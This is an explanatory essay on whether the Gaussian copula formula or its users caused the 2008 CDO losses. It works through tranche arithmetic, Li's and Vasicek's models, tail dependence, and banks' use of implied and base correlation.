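# The Gaussian copula and the 2008 financial crisis: was the formula at fault, or its users?

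## Pooled debt, the 2008 losses and the accusation against one formula

The Gaussian copula is a formula for estimating how likely it is that many borrowers will default together. In the early 2000s banks and credit rating agencies began to use it on collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), securities that pass on the income and losses of a pool of debts to investors ranked by who takes losses first. Many CDOs held American mortgage debt, and their losses in 2007 and 2008 were a central part of the worst financial crisis since the 1930s. In February 2009 Wired magazine published Felix Salmon's *Recipe for Disaster* (2009), subtitled "The Formula that Killed Wall Street". The formula was the Gaussian copula, which the statistician David X. Li had brought to the credit markets. People have argued ever since about whether the fault lay with the formula or with its users. The answer matters in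 other fields too, because people who estimate the risk of rare disasters, such as a catastrophe from advanced AI, combine several uncertain probabilities into a single figure.

### A pool of three loans

Suppose a bank pools three loans of $1, each with a 10 percent chance of default, and a borrower who defaults repays nothing. The bank sells three ranked claims on the pool, called tranches, each promising $1. The equity tranche takes the first dollar of loss, so its holder loses everything if any borrower defaults. The mezzanine tranche loses if at least two borrowers default, and the senior tranche loses only if all three do. A tranche's attachment point is the share of the pool that must be lost before that tranche starts to lose money. Here it is zero for the equity tranche, one third for the mezzanine and two thirds for the senior. Investors in the senior tranche accept a lower return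 because they are the last to lose money.

Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009) calculated in *The Economics of Structured Finance* that if the borrowers in this pool default independently, the senior tranche has a 0.1 percent chance of failing (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), although each loan behind it has a 10 percent chance. If the borrowers always default together, the ranking protects nobody, and all three tranches have a 10 percent chance of failing.

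Real borrowers fall somewhere between. Suppose each borrower's chance of default is normally 5 percent, but a recession raises it to 55 percent in one year out of ten. The average is still 10 percent, but the defaults now share a cause.

| Tranche | Fails if | Independent defaults | Shared recession | Always together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | all three default | 0.1% | 1.7% | 10% |
| Mezzanine | at least two default | 2.8% | 6.4% | 10% |
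| Equity | at least one defaults | 27.1% | 21.9% | 10% |

Each column adds up to 30 percent because the pool loses 30 cents on average whatever the pattern of defaults. Default correlation, the tendency of borrowers to default together, only moves the loss from the bottom of the ranking towards the top. Nobody can therefore work out how safe the senior tranche is by studying the loans one at a time. The Gaussian copula is one way to account for correlation. It combines the separate default probabilities with a figure for correlation to give the probability of each possible total loss.

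Correlation also determines the tranche's credit rating, a letter grade from an agency such as Moody's, Standard & Poor's or Fitch that reflects a security's likelihood of default or, at some agencies, its expected loss. Coval and colleagues reproduced Fitch's ten-year default rates for corporate bonds, which were 0.19 percent at AAA, the top grade, and 7.26 percent at BBB−, the lowest investment grade. If the percentages in the table were ten-year figures, the senior tranche would earn AAA in the first column, a single A in the second and a speculative grade in the third, even though the underlying loans are the same. The rating limited who could buy the tranche, because some investors may buy only highly rated debt. Roughly 60 percent of pooled and tranched securities worldwide were rated AAA, compared with less than 1 percent of corporate issues.

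An asset-backed security (ABS) is a bond paid from a pool of consumer debts, such as car loans or subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with weak credit records. An ABS usually has tranches of its own. Banks created ABS CDOs by putting middle-ranking tranches from many subprime pools into a new pool and ranking the investors again. The FCIC, the commission Congress set up to investigate the crisis, similarly described CDOs as instruments that buy and pool the riskier tranches of mortgage securities.

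A second round of ranking can turn risky tranches into a claim that looks safer than the original loans. In a pool of two loans that each default 10 percent of the time, the equity tranche fails 19 percent of the time. Coval and colleagues combined two such tranches from separate pools, ranked the investors again, and got a senior claim that fails only 3.6 percent of the time. That figure depends on the two pools defaulting independently, but two pools of subprime mortgages both depend on American house prices. Re-pooling also magnifies mistakes about the loans. In a larger simulation, with 40 pools of 100 bonds, they doubled each bond's chance of default from 5 to 10 percent. The senior tranche of an ordinary CDO lost 0.01 percent of its expected payoff, while a mezzanine tranche from the second round, initially rated AAA, lost half.

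A credit default swap (CDS) pays the buyer if a named borrower defaults, in return for a regular premium. *Slices of Risk*, a front-page Wall Street Journal article (Whitehouse 2005), gives the example of an investor who pays $500,000 a year to insure $10 million of General Motors bonds. The buyer need not own the bonds, so banks could fill a pool with swaps instead of debts. This made a "synthetic" CDO, and banks could create as many as they could find investors for.

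### From house prices to autumn 2008

American house prices stopped rising in 2006 and then fell. Subprime lending had grown from $96.8 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006, according to Coval and colleagues, and many of the borrowers now owed more than their homes were worth. Missed payments rose somewhat in 2006 and steeply in 2007. Losses on the loans, and fear of more, led to losses on the ABS that held them and then on the CDOs that held the ABS, according to Mondaq's *Subprime and Synthetic CDOs Structure Risk and Valuation*. During 2007 Moody's downgraded 31 percent of all the ABS CDO tranches it had rated, and 14 percent of those that had started at AAA. Credit markets seized up that August. New CDO issues worldwide fell from $180.1 billion in the last quarter of 2006 to $29.9 billion a year later, according to the *Research Quarterly* (2008) of SIFMA, the American securities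 industry's trade association. By August 2008 an index of BBB-rated subprime securities from early 2007 had fallen from above 98 cents on the dollar to about 5. Banks that had kept CDO tranches on their own books wrote off enormous sums. On 15 September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, and a day later the US government rescued AIG, an insurer that had sold credit default swaps on the senior tranches of CDOs. Banks all but stopped lending to one another, and in October Congress authorised $700 billion to support the financial system.

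### What Salmon claimed

Five months after Lehman's collapse, Salmon blamed the method Li had published in 2000, which he said had been adopted by everyone from bond investors and banks to rating agencies and regulators. The evidence is good for banks and agencies. Darrell Duffie, a Stanford finance professor who had served on an academic committee at Moody's, told Salmon that the corporate CDO world relied "almost exclusively" on the model, and Coval and colleagues found versions of it in the standard rating software of all three big agencies. Salmon gave no example of a regulator using it. Duffie was also talking about corporate CDOs, whose pools hold company debt, whereas the downgrades of 2007 fell most heavily on ABS CDOs. Salmon made the big step from one to the other without comment.

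He also complained that the formula reduced all the relationships between borrowers to one number. Managers who did not understand the model could still grasp a single correlation figure, and they acted on it. Paul Wilmott, a consultant and lecturer in quantitative finance, told Salmon that no single quantity can capture how two assets are related. His example was two makers of running shoes, which prosper together while the market grows but diverge when one takes customers from the other. This is a fair objection to common practice but a weaker one to the mathematics, since a Gaussian copula can take a different correlation for every pair of borrowers.

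Salmon made a mistake when he explained correlation. He imagined two schoolgirls who each have a 5 percent chance of winning a spelling bee, and gave the correlation as −1 because only one can win. On the standard definition it is about −0.05, because nearly all the time neither girl wins and their results match. The mistake does not undermine his argument, though he accused the bankers of misreading a correlation number too.

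Salmon's account of where the correlation came from has a more serious problem. He wrote that Li inferred it from CDS prices, so that if the swaps on two borrowers rose and fell together, the model treated their defaults as correlated. By his account, the correlations came out much too low because the swaps had existed for less than a decade, while house prices soared. But Li (2000), in *On Default Correlation*, used bond prices and similar market data to derive each borrower's own chance of default, year by year. Combining these forecasts requires a correlation as a separate input. Li showed that his approach to this step matched that of CreditMetrics, an existing system that used the correlation between companies' asset values. Whitehouse had already described the model as if the individual forecasts produced a correlation, so Salmon may have repeated his mistake.

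A narrower criticism still holds, about what people put into the model and why. Anyone who estimated joint mortgage defaults from the boom years was using data that included no nationwide fall in house prices. Kai Gilkes, who had worked at rating agencies for ten years, told Salmon that the agencies could not have rated any mortgage-backed CDO if they had allowed for such a fall.

There were plenty of warnings about the formula, though it may be too strong to say they were ignored. Wilmott wrote in 1998 that financial correlations are "notoriously unstable". Duffie said that banks regularly rang him to ask what the copula was, and that he always told them it was unsuitable for valuation or risk management. Li himself told Whitehouse in 2005 that "very few people understand the essence of the model". His remark appeared on the front page of the country's main financial newspaper, a few months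 after hedge funds had lost heavily on trades that relied on the formula. But JPMorgan's head of market risk assured Whitehouse that the bank was "not stupid enough" to think the model omniscient and that it used many other measures. Sociologists who later interviewed quants, the specialists who build and run such models, found a good deal of distrust of the formula and had to explain why it stayed in use.

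To show the formula's effect, Salmon pointed to the growth of the CDO market from $275 billion in 2000 to $4.7 trillion in 2006, a seventeenfold rise. Industry data do not support the second figure for CDOs in the ordinary sense. Federal Reserve figures, based on SIFMA data, put the amount outstanding at $228 billion in 2000 and $1.07 trillion in 2006, a rise of a little under five times. Blundell-Wignall's OECD paper *Structured Products* (2007) gave $1.3 trillion for June 2007, or closer to $3 trillion with the synthetic CDOs for which investors had put up no money. Celent, a consultancy, estimated close to $2 trillion for the end of 2006 in *Collateralized Debt Obligations Market*.

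Salmon's total may come from a broader count of synthetic CDOs, which varies widely with the measure used. In an earlier blog post, Salmon cited figures that put one year's sales of synthetic CDOs at $450 billion by face value and $1,554 billion after an adjustment for risk. But his figure for 2000 is close to the Federal Reserve's narrow count, so he was probably comparing a narrow measure in 2000 with a broad one in 2006. His figure for credit default swaps at the end of 2007, more than $62 trillion, is closer to the Federal Reserve's figure of $58.2 trillion. But that is the face value of all the debt insured, including corporate debt, and is far more than anyone stood to lose.

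A fivefold rise in six years is still a boom, and it followed Li's paper, but other factors also contributed. Blundell-Wignall attributed much of the growth to low interest rates, which led investors to seek better returns, and Coval and colleagues stressed the appeal of a AAA rating combined with an attractive yield.

### Three questions in one slogan

Much of the defence is already in Salmon's article, despite its subtitle. "Li can't be blamed," Gilkes told Salmon; the blame belonged to the bankers who misinterpreted the model, and the danger came from every trader using it at once. Salmon said on American public radio the next day, in Marketplace's *Did math formula cause financial crisis?* (2009), that the fault was "really with Wall Street". If only a few people had used the formula, he added, they would have lost money and the system would have been fine. The American Statistical Association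 gave him its 2010 award for statistical reporting, and in February 2012 the statistics magazine Significance reprinted his article (2009) as *The formula that killed Wall Street*. The editors' introduction called the formula "misunderstood and misused" and blamed the bubble on the "laziness and greed" of quants and their managers.

The word "killed" covers three separate questions. The first is whether the formula was wrong, meaning that it misdescribes how defaults cluster even when its inputs are right. The second is whether its use helped cause the losses, so that banks would have made and kept fewer bad securities with a different method or none. The third is who or what deserves the blame, which depends on what the users knew and what they gained by continuing to use the formula.

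The people Salmon quoted were often answering different questions. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a hedge fund manager who wrote *The Black Swan*, was talking about the formula when he said of the copula that "the thing never worked". Gilkes was talking about whether Li was to blame, so one can agree with both men. Salmon's market figures are relevant only to what caused the losses. A wrong formula might have done little damage if bankers would have made the same trades with some other justification. A sound formula can also do a lot of damage if its inputs are wrong. The arithmetic for independent defaults in the three-loan pool is correct, but if a bank enters a default rate of 10 percent for loans that really default 30 percent of the time, the senior tranche will fail 27 times as often as the bank calculated.

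## How the formula turns single default risks into a loss estimate

The three-loan pool has only eight possible outcomes, so anyone can work it out by hand. For a pool of 125 borrowers, the number of possible outcomes has 38 digits, and no history of defaults could supply a probability for each one. *Theoretical Problems in Credit Portfolio Modeling* (Li, 2023) says banks needed a model that could handle pools of 5 to 200 borrowers, keep all the information about each borrower, include correlation, and run fast enough for someone managing thousands of trades. The Gaussian copula meets these requirements by giving every borrower an imaginary score.

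### Two borrowers

The bank first needs each company's probability of default, p, over some period. Li estimated this from market prices. If a company has to pay 3 percentage points more interest than a safe borrower, and its creditors would recover half their money after a default, the extra interest covers a default risk of roughly 6 percent a year, because a 6 percent chance of losing half the money is an average loss of 3 percent. Li preferred prices to the rating agencies' default records, partly because a trading desk's profits depend on today's prices and partly because the agencies had reacted slowly to the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s.

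The model then draws the company's score from a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean zero and standard deviation one. The company defaults if its score falls below a threshold, which the modeller sets so that the probability of default is p. If N(z) is the probability that a normal score is below z, its inverse, N⁻¹, turns a probability into a threshold. The default threshold is therefore N⁻¹(p), or −1.645 when p is 5 percent. For a company, the score roughly represents the value of its assets, and the company fails when they are worth less than its debts.

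So far the model has only handed back the 5 percent that went into it. The score becomes useful when there is a second company. If the two scores are independent, both companies default 0.25 percent of the time. The Gaussian copula draws the two scores from a two-dimensional bell curve instead, with a correlation between them. Li's formula for this case, the one that Wired printed, is:

Pr[T_A < 1, T_B < 1] = N₂(N⁻¹(F_A(1)), N⁻¹(F_B(1)), γ)

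T_A is the time until company A defaults, and F_A(1) is the probability that it defaults within a year. T_B and F_B(1) are the same for company B. N₂ is the probability that two normally distributed scores, one for each company, with correlation γ, both fall below thresholds set by the companies' default probabilities. If each company has a 5 percent chance of defaulting within a year and γ is 0.3, the chance that both default is 0.71 percent, nearly three times what it would be if their defaults were independent.

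The 0.3 is a correlation between scores. The correlation between the defaults themselves, counting each as a yes or a no, is only about 0.10 in this example. Li similarly noted that default times are much less correlated than asset values. A banker who took "30 percent correlation" to mean that companies would fail together 30 percent of the time was mistaken.

The word "copula" comes from a theorem that the mathematician Abe Sklar published in 1959. Sklar showed that any joint distribution of several variables can be split into the separate distribution of each variable and a function, the copula, that fully describes how the variables depend on one another. Conversely, a modeller can combine any set of separate distributions with any copula to get a valid joint distribution. This made the method attractive to banks, which could estimate each borrower's risk first and deal with dependence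 afterwards. But the theorem doesn't determine which copula to use. Li wrote that the problem of joining the separate default risks "has no unique solution", and he listed other copulas besides the Gaussian.

### A whole pool

A pool of 125 borrowers has 7,750 pairs, and in principle each pair could have its own correlation. Most users simplified. Donnelly and Embrechts (2010), in *The Devil Is in the Tails*, set out the common version, in which every score has one ingredient that all the borrowers share and one that belongs to the borrower alone:

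score of borrower i = √ρ · Z + √(1−ρ) · εᵢ

Z is the common factor, which users usually read as the state of the economy, and εᵢ is borrower i's own luck. Z and all the εᵢ are independent normal variables. The number ρ, between zero and one, sets how much Z matters and is also the correlation between any two borrowers' scores.

The simplification helps because borrowers depend on one another only through Z, the state of the economy. For a given Z, their defaults are independent, and each has the probability N[(N⁻¹(p) − √ρ·Z)/√(1−ρ)]. If p is 5 percent and ρ is 0.3, 2.5 percent of borrowers default when the economy is exactly average (Z = 0), and 26 percent default when it is two standard deviations below average (Z = −2). A state at least that bad occurs about once in 44 draws. If ρ is 0.1 instead, the two default rates are 4.1 and 14 percent.

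To get the loss distribution, the modeller works out the spread of losses for each possible state of the economy and averages over all the states, weighting each by its probability. *Models for Default Correlation*, a set of university lecture slides, gives the sum for a pool of limited size. For a very large pool of equal loans there is a shortcut, which the probability theorist Oldrich Vasicek found. Individual luck evens out in a large pool, so the share of borrowers who default is simply the default probability for that state of the economy. Losses exceed a given level whenever Z is low enough, and the bell curve gives the chance of that. The result is:

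P(L ≤ x) = N[(√(1−ρ)·N⁻¹(x) − N⁻¹(p)) / √ρ]

L is the share of the pool that defaults, x is any level between zero and one, p is each loan's probability of default, and ρ is the correlation between any two scores. N and N⁻¹ are defined as before.

According to Donnelly and Embrechts, the senior tranche typically made up about 80 percent of a CDO, so it began to lose money once losses exceeded 20 percent of the pool. Suppose again that each loan has a 5 percent chance of default and that nobody recovers anything. N⁻¹(0.2) is −0.842. With ρ at 0.1, the expression in the square brackets is 2.68, which gives a 99.63 percent chance that losses stay within 20 percent and a 0.37 percent chance that they exceed it. With ρ at 0.3, the expression is 1.72 and the chance of exceeding 20 percent is 4.3 percent. Raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.3 therefore makes a loss to the senior tranche more than eleven times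 as likely, even though each loan still has a 5 percent chance of default.

| Share of the pool that defaults | Probability at ρ = 0.1 | Probability at ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 3.8% | 29% |
| Over 10% | 8.7% | 14.8% |
| Over 20% | 0.37% | 4.3% |
| Over 30% | 0.014% | 1.4% |

The average loss is 5 percent in both columns. Higher correlation makes both very good and very bad outcomes more common, and the effect is larger for more extreme outcomes. The chance of losing over 30 percent of the pool rises about a hundredfold. If ρ is close to one, the pool behaves like a single loan that is either repaid or defaults.

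As in the three-loan pool, more correlation hurts the senior holders and helps the equity holders, but it can hurt or help the mezzanine holders. Donnelly and Embrechts worked through a pool of 125 bonds whose mezzanine tranche absorbs the fourth, fifth and sixth defaults. More correlation raised the expected loss on that tranche when each bond had a 1 percent chance of default, and lowered it when each had a 4 percent chance. This caused trouble once banks began using the model to infer correlation from market prices.

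### From bank loans to broken hearts

Vasicek left Czechoslovakia after the Soviet invasion, and the San Francisco bank Wells Fargo hired him in late 1968. *The Formula That Killed Wall Street* (2014), by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Taylor Spears, draws on an interview with him to describe what followed. In 1983 he joined Diversified Corporate Loans, a new firm that wanted banks to swap some of their own loans for shares in a much larger pool. To set the terms of a swap, someone had to estimate how many borrowers might fail together. Vasicek had almost no data on this. He took the standard model of how asset values move and added the most familiar kind of dependence, the multivariate normal distribution. The banks were not interested in the swaps, but he developed the model, including the large-pool formula, between 1987 and 1991. He did not publish it at the time, but photocopies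 circulated. Li remembers seeing a photocopy of a handwritten original, which he called "one of the most beautiful math I had ever seen in practice".

J.P. Morgan used the same structure in CreditMetrics, the credit risk software it released in 1997. The bank dropped Vasicek's neat formula because few people would believe a model in which every company has the same chance of bankruptcy. Instead, CreditMetrics drew correlated normal scores for all the borrowers, counted the defaults, and repeated this many times. Neither Vasicek nor J.P. Morgan used the word copula. Their models estimated whether a company would default within a single period, such as a year, but not when.

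Li's approach drew on life insurance. People are more likely to die after losing a spouse, which actuaries call "broken heart" syndrome. This affects annuities that pay until both members of a couple have died, but insurers priced them as if the two deaths were independent. In 1996 Jed Frees, Jacques Carriere and Emiliano Valdez used copulas to model the dependence, and found that accounting for it reduced the value of such an annuity by around 5 percent. Li, who had taught alongside Carriere at the University of Manitoba, saw that a company's default resembles a death, and that he could describe a borrower by the whole distribution of its survival time.

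Li's real addition was to model when each company defaults. A CDO or a credit default swap runs for years, and its value depends on when defaults happen as well as on how many there are. One of Li's examples is a contract that pays a dollar when the first of five companies defaults, if that happens within two years. A model that covers only the first year cannot value this contract. Each company defaults at a steady rate of 10 percent a year. To price the contract, Li drew five correlated normal scores, converted each into a default date, noted the earliest, and repeated this 50,000 times. The contract is worth about 58 cents if the companies are independent and about 16 cents if they always fail together.

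Copulas existed before Li, and others had used normal dependence for credit risk. He showed that CreditMetrics was already using a Gaussian copula, since its calculation over one year gives the same answer as his two-borrower formula. Donnelly and Embrechts point out that he proposed the general method of joining default times with a copula and used the Gaussian as an example. But he worked that example out in full, and its link to a system banks already had gave them an obvious reason to choose it. The alternatives were awkward. The slides *Models for Default Correlation* list three others, including "infectious" defaults, in which one failure raises the risk of the next. They describe the intuition behind that model as good but the model itself as hard to calibrate, meaning hard to fit to data.

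Li also took his correlation from CreditMetrics, not from the prices of credit default swaps as Salmon wrote. He referred readers to CreditManager, a program from his employer, the RiskMetrics Group, for the figures. Credit default swaps appear in the paper as contracts to be priced. Li therefore did not make the error Salmon described, but this does not excuse anyone who later applied the method to home loans, because his borrowers were companies and the paper has no method for estimating the correlation between mortgages.

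The need for faster calculations pushed banks further towards using the single number. Banks that hedged CDO tranches had to recalculate their positions daily, and MacKenzie and Spears heard of one bank where the simulations took more than forty hours. In the early 2000s, Jon Gregory and Jean-Paul Laurent of the French bank BNP Paribas were among those who introduced the common factor, Z, to speed up the work by removing the need for most of the simulation.

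### What the bell curve misses

The best-known mathematical objection to the formula concerns extreme events. If one borrower defaults, there is some probability that a second one does too. The value this probability approaches as both borrowers become safer, and their defaults rarer, is called the tail dependence. For a Gaussian copula, it is zero at any correlation below one, so very rare disasters are almost independent of each other in the model.

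The t copula behaves differently because it multiplies all the Gaussian scores by the same random number, which is usually near one but occasionally large, and moves the thresholds to keep each borrower's own risk the same. A large multiplier makes all the scores extreme at once. This happens more often when a parameter called the degrees of freedom is lower. With 4 degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.3, the tail dependence is about 0.16. The table gives the chance that a second borrower defaults if the first has defaulted.

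| Each borrower's own risk | Gaussian, correlation 0.3 | Gaussian, correlation 0.49 | t copula, correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 24% | 24% |
| 1% | 5.6% | 12% | 19% |
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 5% | 17% |
| Limit | 0% | 0% | 16% |

The middle column separates two complaints that are often confused, that users set the correlation too low and that the Gaussian copula has the wrong shape. At a default risk of 5 percent, raising the Gaussian correlation from 0.3 to 0.49 gives the same answer as the t copula, so the problem there is the correlation. That correction works only at that level of risk. For borrowers with a 0.1 percent risk, the corrected Gaussian copula gives 5 percent and the t copula gives 17 percent, a gap that comes from the Gaussian shape. This gap matters most for pools of very safe assets, because risky loans are far from the limit of zero default risk.

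Donnelly and Embrechts answer "categorically no" to the suggestion that the flaw exists only in theory. They drew 5,000 pairs of values from a Gaussian copula and 5,000 from a Gumbel copula, matched so that both had a linear correlation of about 0.7. Both values were more than two standard deviations above average in 43 of the Gaussian pairs and 70 of the Gumbel pairs. Beyond three standard deviations, the counts were 1 and 5. The second comparison uses only six pairs, though mathematically the gap should widen in this way. The Gumbel copula links high values of its variables but not low ones, whereas in a model of default times the danger lies in low values, which represent early defaults. A bank would therefore have to reverse the copula so that it linked low values instead.

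Statisticians had known about the problem since Masaaki Sibuya published a proof in 1960, and people in finance heard about it before Li's paper came out. Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann (1999), in *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management*, used counterexamples to show that several common beliefs about correlation are false. They argued that people took facts that hold for the normal distribution and its close relatives and assumed that they hold everywhere. One such belief, which the Gaussian and Gumbel samples above disprove, is that the separate distributions and a correlation together fix the joint distribution. They also addressed the warning directly to risk managers in *Pitfalls and alternatives*, an article for Risk magazine.

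Embrechts also gave a talk on this work at Columbia University on 27 March 1999. By his account, the talk explicitly covered the Gaussian copula's lack of tail dependence, and Li came up to him in the coffee break and said he wanted to use copulas on CDOs. Li's paper, first drafted that September, does not discuss tail dependence. Embrechts told this story after the crash, while defending his profession, but the 1999 publications support his account of the general warning.

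He and Donnelly go further and say that many companies would have avoided AAA-rated senior tranches if they had tested the prices with a Gumbel or t copula. That is plausible for some buyers, but he and Donnelly do not reprice a tranche to show it. A t copula with a low enough correlation would also have made the tranches look safe.

### Objections that a different copula would not meet

Using one correlation for every pair of borrowers is a shortcut that the Gaussian copula does not require. Donnelly and Embrechts call it a "tenuous assumption". Salmon also complains that Li's approach treated correlation as constant over time, but this applies just as much to a t copula with a fixed correlation.

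The model can produce what looks like a change in correlation even when ρ is constant. With p at 5 percent and ρ at 0.3, the default rate is 0.4 percent when the economy is one standard deviation above average and 26 percent when it is two below. Someone who lived through both might well say that correlations "soared", as Salmon did of the housing bust, although ρ had not changed. A wave of defaults is therefore weak evidence that the correlation has changed, since it fits equally well with a correlation that was high all along without anyone noticing.

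The model's failure to account for change over time is harder to fix. Li's model produces default dates as they look today, but it doesn't describe how a borrower's default risk, or the price of insuring against it, might change by next month. Banks needed such a description because they hedged their CDO positions against those changes. Donnelly and Embrechts say that copulas are "inherently static" and that letting the parameters vary with time does not help when markets become extreme. Mikosch, in *Copulas*, gives a related technical reason that also applies to every copula. Before applying a copula, the modeller converts each variable to a common scale from zero to one, and in a series of observations this can destroy patterns over time in the original values.

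The common factor, Z, does not represent a specific economic variable such as house prices or unemployment. A risk manager can use the model to estimate losses if Z falls to −2, but the model offers no way to convert a 20 percent fall in house prices into a value of Z. Donnelly and Embrechts blame the crisis partly on "totally insufficient" economic modelling and stress-testing of the American housing market. Someone had to do that work outside the formula, whichever copula the bank used.

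The most general difficulty is estimating the correlation, and good years are a poor guide to it. In the good economy above, a pool with ρ at 0.3 has a default rate of 0.4 percent, while one with ρ at 0.1 has a rate of 1.9 percent, so the more dangerous pool looks safer. A lender who has seen only good times cannot tell sound loans from ordinary loans that all depend on the same boom. Any model that depends on how defaults cluster will go wrong if its user mistakes the second kind for the first. Vasicek had hardly any data to settle such questions in the 1980s, and MacKenzie and Spears report that estimating the correlations was still tricky twenty years later. By then banks had found a much easier source of numbers, the market prices of the tranches themselves.

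## How banks fitted the model to market prices and traded on it

By 2004, banks could look up the prices of tranches because they had changed what they sold. Investors in CDOs mostly wanted mezzanine tranches, which combined an investment-grade rating with a good return but made up only a small part of each deal. MacKenzie and Spears recount that banks began to sell these tranches on their own in the early 2000s. In a single-tranche synthetic CDO, a bank and a client (often a smaller bank) agree on a list of companies. The client receives a regular premium for bearing the losses that one tranche of a pool of those companies' debts would suffer, such as the 3–6 percent tranche. Nobody has to buy the debts or find investors for the other tranches.

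The client has in effect sold the bank insurance, which traders call protection, on the tranche. If the companies' finances improve, this protection becomes less valuable and the bank records a loss. To offset that risk, the bank sells credit default swaps on each company in the list, in an amount set by the hedge ratio, or delta. Suppose a slight rise in the cost of insuring Ford's debt adds $1,000 to the value of a swap on $1 million of that debt but only $300 to the value of the tranche protection. The bank then needs to sell swaps on $300,000 of Ford's debt.

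The $300 comes from a model and changes as prices move and time passes, so the bank has to keep recalculating its deltas for the five to ten years a contract lasts. MacKenzie, in *End-of-the-World Trade*, describes banks running such calculations overnight on several hundred linked computers. Some banks could not add more computers because their air conditioning could not remove the heat.

Selling swaps protected a bank against changes in each company's default risk, but not against a change in the correlation the market assumed. The bank could not look that correlation up, so some dealers used 30 percent for every pair of companies, and others used the correlation between share prices.

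In 2003 and 2004 the leading dealers created two credit indices, iTraxx for Europe and CDX for North America, each covering 125 investment-grade companies. Traders could buy or sell protection on a whole index or on standard tranches of it, such as 3–6 percent of losses on iTraxx or 3–7 percent on CDX. Because everyone traded the same tranches, their prices were public and credible. Banks could now calculate the correlation that made the model match a tranche's market price, and "correlation traders" began to bet on how that correlation would change. Auditors accepted it as an observed figure, which helped traders to have their profits recognised early. But the traders had observed only the price, and someone using a different model would have drawn a different conclusion about correlation from it.

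### Running the model backwards

Normally a bank puts a correlation into the model and gets a fair premium for a tranche. To run the model backwards, it takes default probabilities from swap prices, assumes that creditors recover the conventional 40 percent of a debt, and tries different correlations until the model's premium matches the market's. The correlation that produces the match is the tranche's implied correlation. The bank must assume that every pair of companies has the same correlation, because one price can determine only one unknown.

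Options traders had long done the same thing with the Black-Scholes model, which they ran backwards to get the volatility implied by an option's price. They could agree on a deal by agreeing on a volatility, and traders in CDO tranches tried to use correlation in the same way. This worked less well, according to MacKenzie and Spears's *A device for being able to book P&L* (2014), because banks had programmed the same model in slightly different ways. Two banks that agreed on a correlation might get premiums of 0.99 and 1.01 percent, a difference large enough to prevent a trade.

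There was a worse problem with the mezzanine tranches. Brigo, Pallavicini and Torresetti (2009), in *Credit Models and the Crisis*, give the market's prices for ten-year protection on iTraxx on 3 August 2005:

| Tranche | Payment at the start | Premium per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3% | 49% | 5.00% |
| 3–6% | none | 3.60% |
| 6–9% | none | 0.82% |
| 9–12% | none | 0.46% |
| 12–22% | none | 0.31% |

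Protection on $10 million of the 3–6 percent tranche cost $360,000 a year. For the 6–9 percent tranche, no correlation reproduced the market premium of 0.82 percent. When Brigo and his co-authors varied the correlation from zero to one, the model's premium stayed between 0.93 and 2.68 percent.

Vasicek's large-pool formula shows how this can happen. Suppose each loan has a 5 percent chance of default and nobody recovers anything. If the correlation is close to zero, the pool loses almost exactly 5 percent and the 6–9 percent tranche loses nothing. If the correlation is one, the whole pool defaults 5 percent of the time, so the tranche's expected loss is 5 percent. Between these extremes, the expected loss rises to 19.5 percent at a correlation of 0.1, reaches a maximum of 21.6 percent at about 0.22, and falls back to 19.5 percent at about 0.46. A market price that implies an expected loss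 of 19.5 percent therefore fits two correlations, and a price that implies 25 percent fits none. (The iTraxx tranche's price was instead too low for the model.) An equity tranche's expected loss only falls as correlation rises, so a price can match at most one correlation.

These failures were common. Brigo and colleagues found that the price of the five-year 3–6 percent iTraxx tranche never implied a unique correlation from March 2005 to October 2007. Even a unique correlation was of little help in pricing a non-standard tranche. A bank that knew the implied correlations for the 3–6 and 6–9 percent tranches had no obvious way to work out one for a 4–15 percent tranche.

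### Base correlation

A team at J.P. Morgan proposed a way round this in 2004. A 6–9 percent tranche is what remains of a 0–9 percent slice after a 0–6 percent slice has been taken away. Both of those slices start at zero, so they behave like equity tranches and each gives one answer at most. Measuring losses in dollars, the bank writes:

expected loss on 6–9% = expected loss on 0–9% (using ρ₉) − expected loss on 0–6% (using ρ₆)

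To find the base correlations, the bank first finds the correlation that reproduces the market price of the 0–3 percent tranche. It keeps that figure and finds the correlation for the 0–6 percent slice that reproduces the market price of the 3–6 percent tranche. It then does the same for the 0–9 percent slice, and so on to the top.

For the 6–9 percent tranche of August 2005, the new method could match any premium from zero to 7.32 percent. Each base correlation also applies to a single loss level rather than a range, and the correlations rise fairly smoothly with the loss level. A bank could therefore price a 4–15 percent tranche by interpolating between known correlations to get values for 4 and 15 percent. The rest of the market soon adopted the method.

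It achieved this by using inconsistent assumptions. The 0–6 and 0–9 percent slices cover the same companies, and the first 6 percent of losses falls in both, but the bank assumes a different pattern of defaults for each slice, even within a single trade. If ρ₉ is far enough above ρ₆, the model can give the 0–9 percent slice a smaller expected loss than the 0–6 percent slice inside it. The 6–9 percent tranche then has a negative expected loss, which would literally mean that bankrupt companies recovered and returned the money. Brigo and colleagues found this problem using prices from August 2005. With the fitted ρ₉ of 38 percent, the tranche's expected loss was slightly below zero in the early years, and when they raised ρ₉ to 48 percent, it was far below zero.

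### What an exact fit is worth

In the one-factor model, correlation describes the pool, so every tranche of the same pool should have the same correlation. But to match market prices, the quants whom MacKenzie and Spears interviewed always had to use a higher correlation for the super-senior tranche, at the very top, than for the mezzanine tranches. Traders called this pattern the correlation skew. The quants took it as a sign that the model was flawed. None of them thought that the market was wrong and that they could make money by betting against the skew.

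One explanation for the price of the super-senior tranche was the investor's administrative costs. The model might value protection on the tranche at 0.03 percent a year, but no investor would read the prospectus, hire a lawyer and get internal approval for so little, so the price ended up nearer 0.10 percent. Part of the premium therefore had nothing to do with defaults, but a bank could match the price only by raising the correlation in the model, which implied a greater tendency for companies to fail together.

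Another interviewee said that a base correlation model "fits the market exactly". The model has five correlations with which to match five prices, and it will match them whenever each price lies within the range it can produce. A match therefore provides almost no evidence about whether defaults follow a Gaussian copula. One quant described the model as just "an elaborate interpolation", and matching the quoted prices does make it useful for estimating the price of a tranche that lies between two quoted ones.

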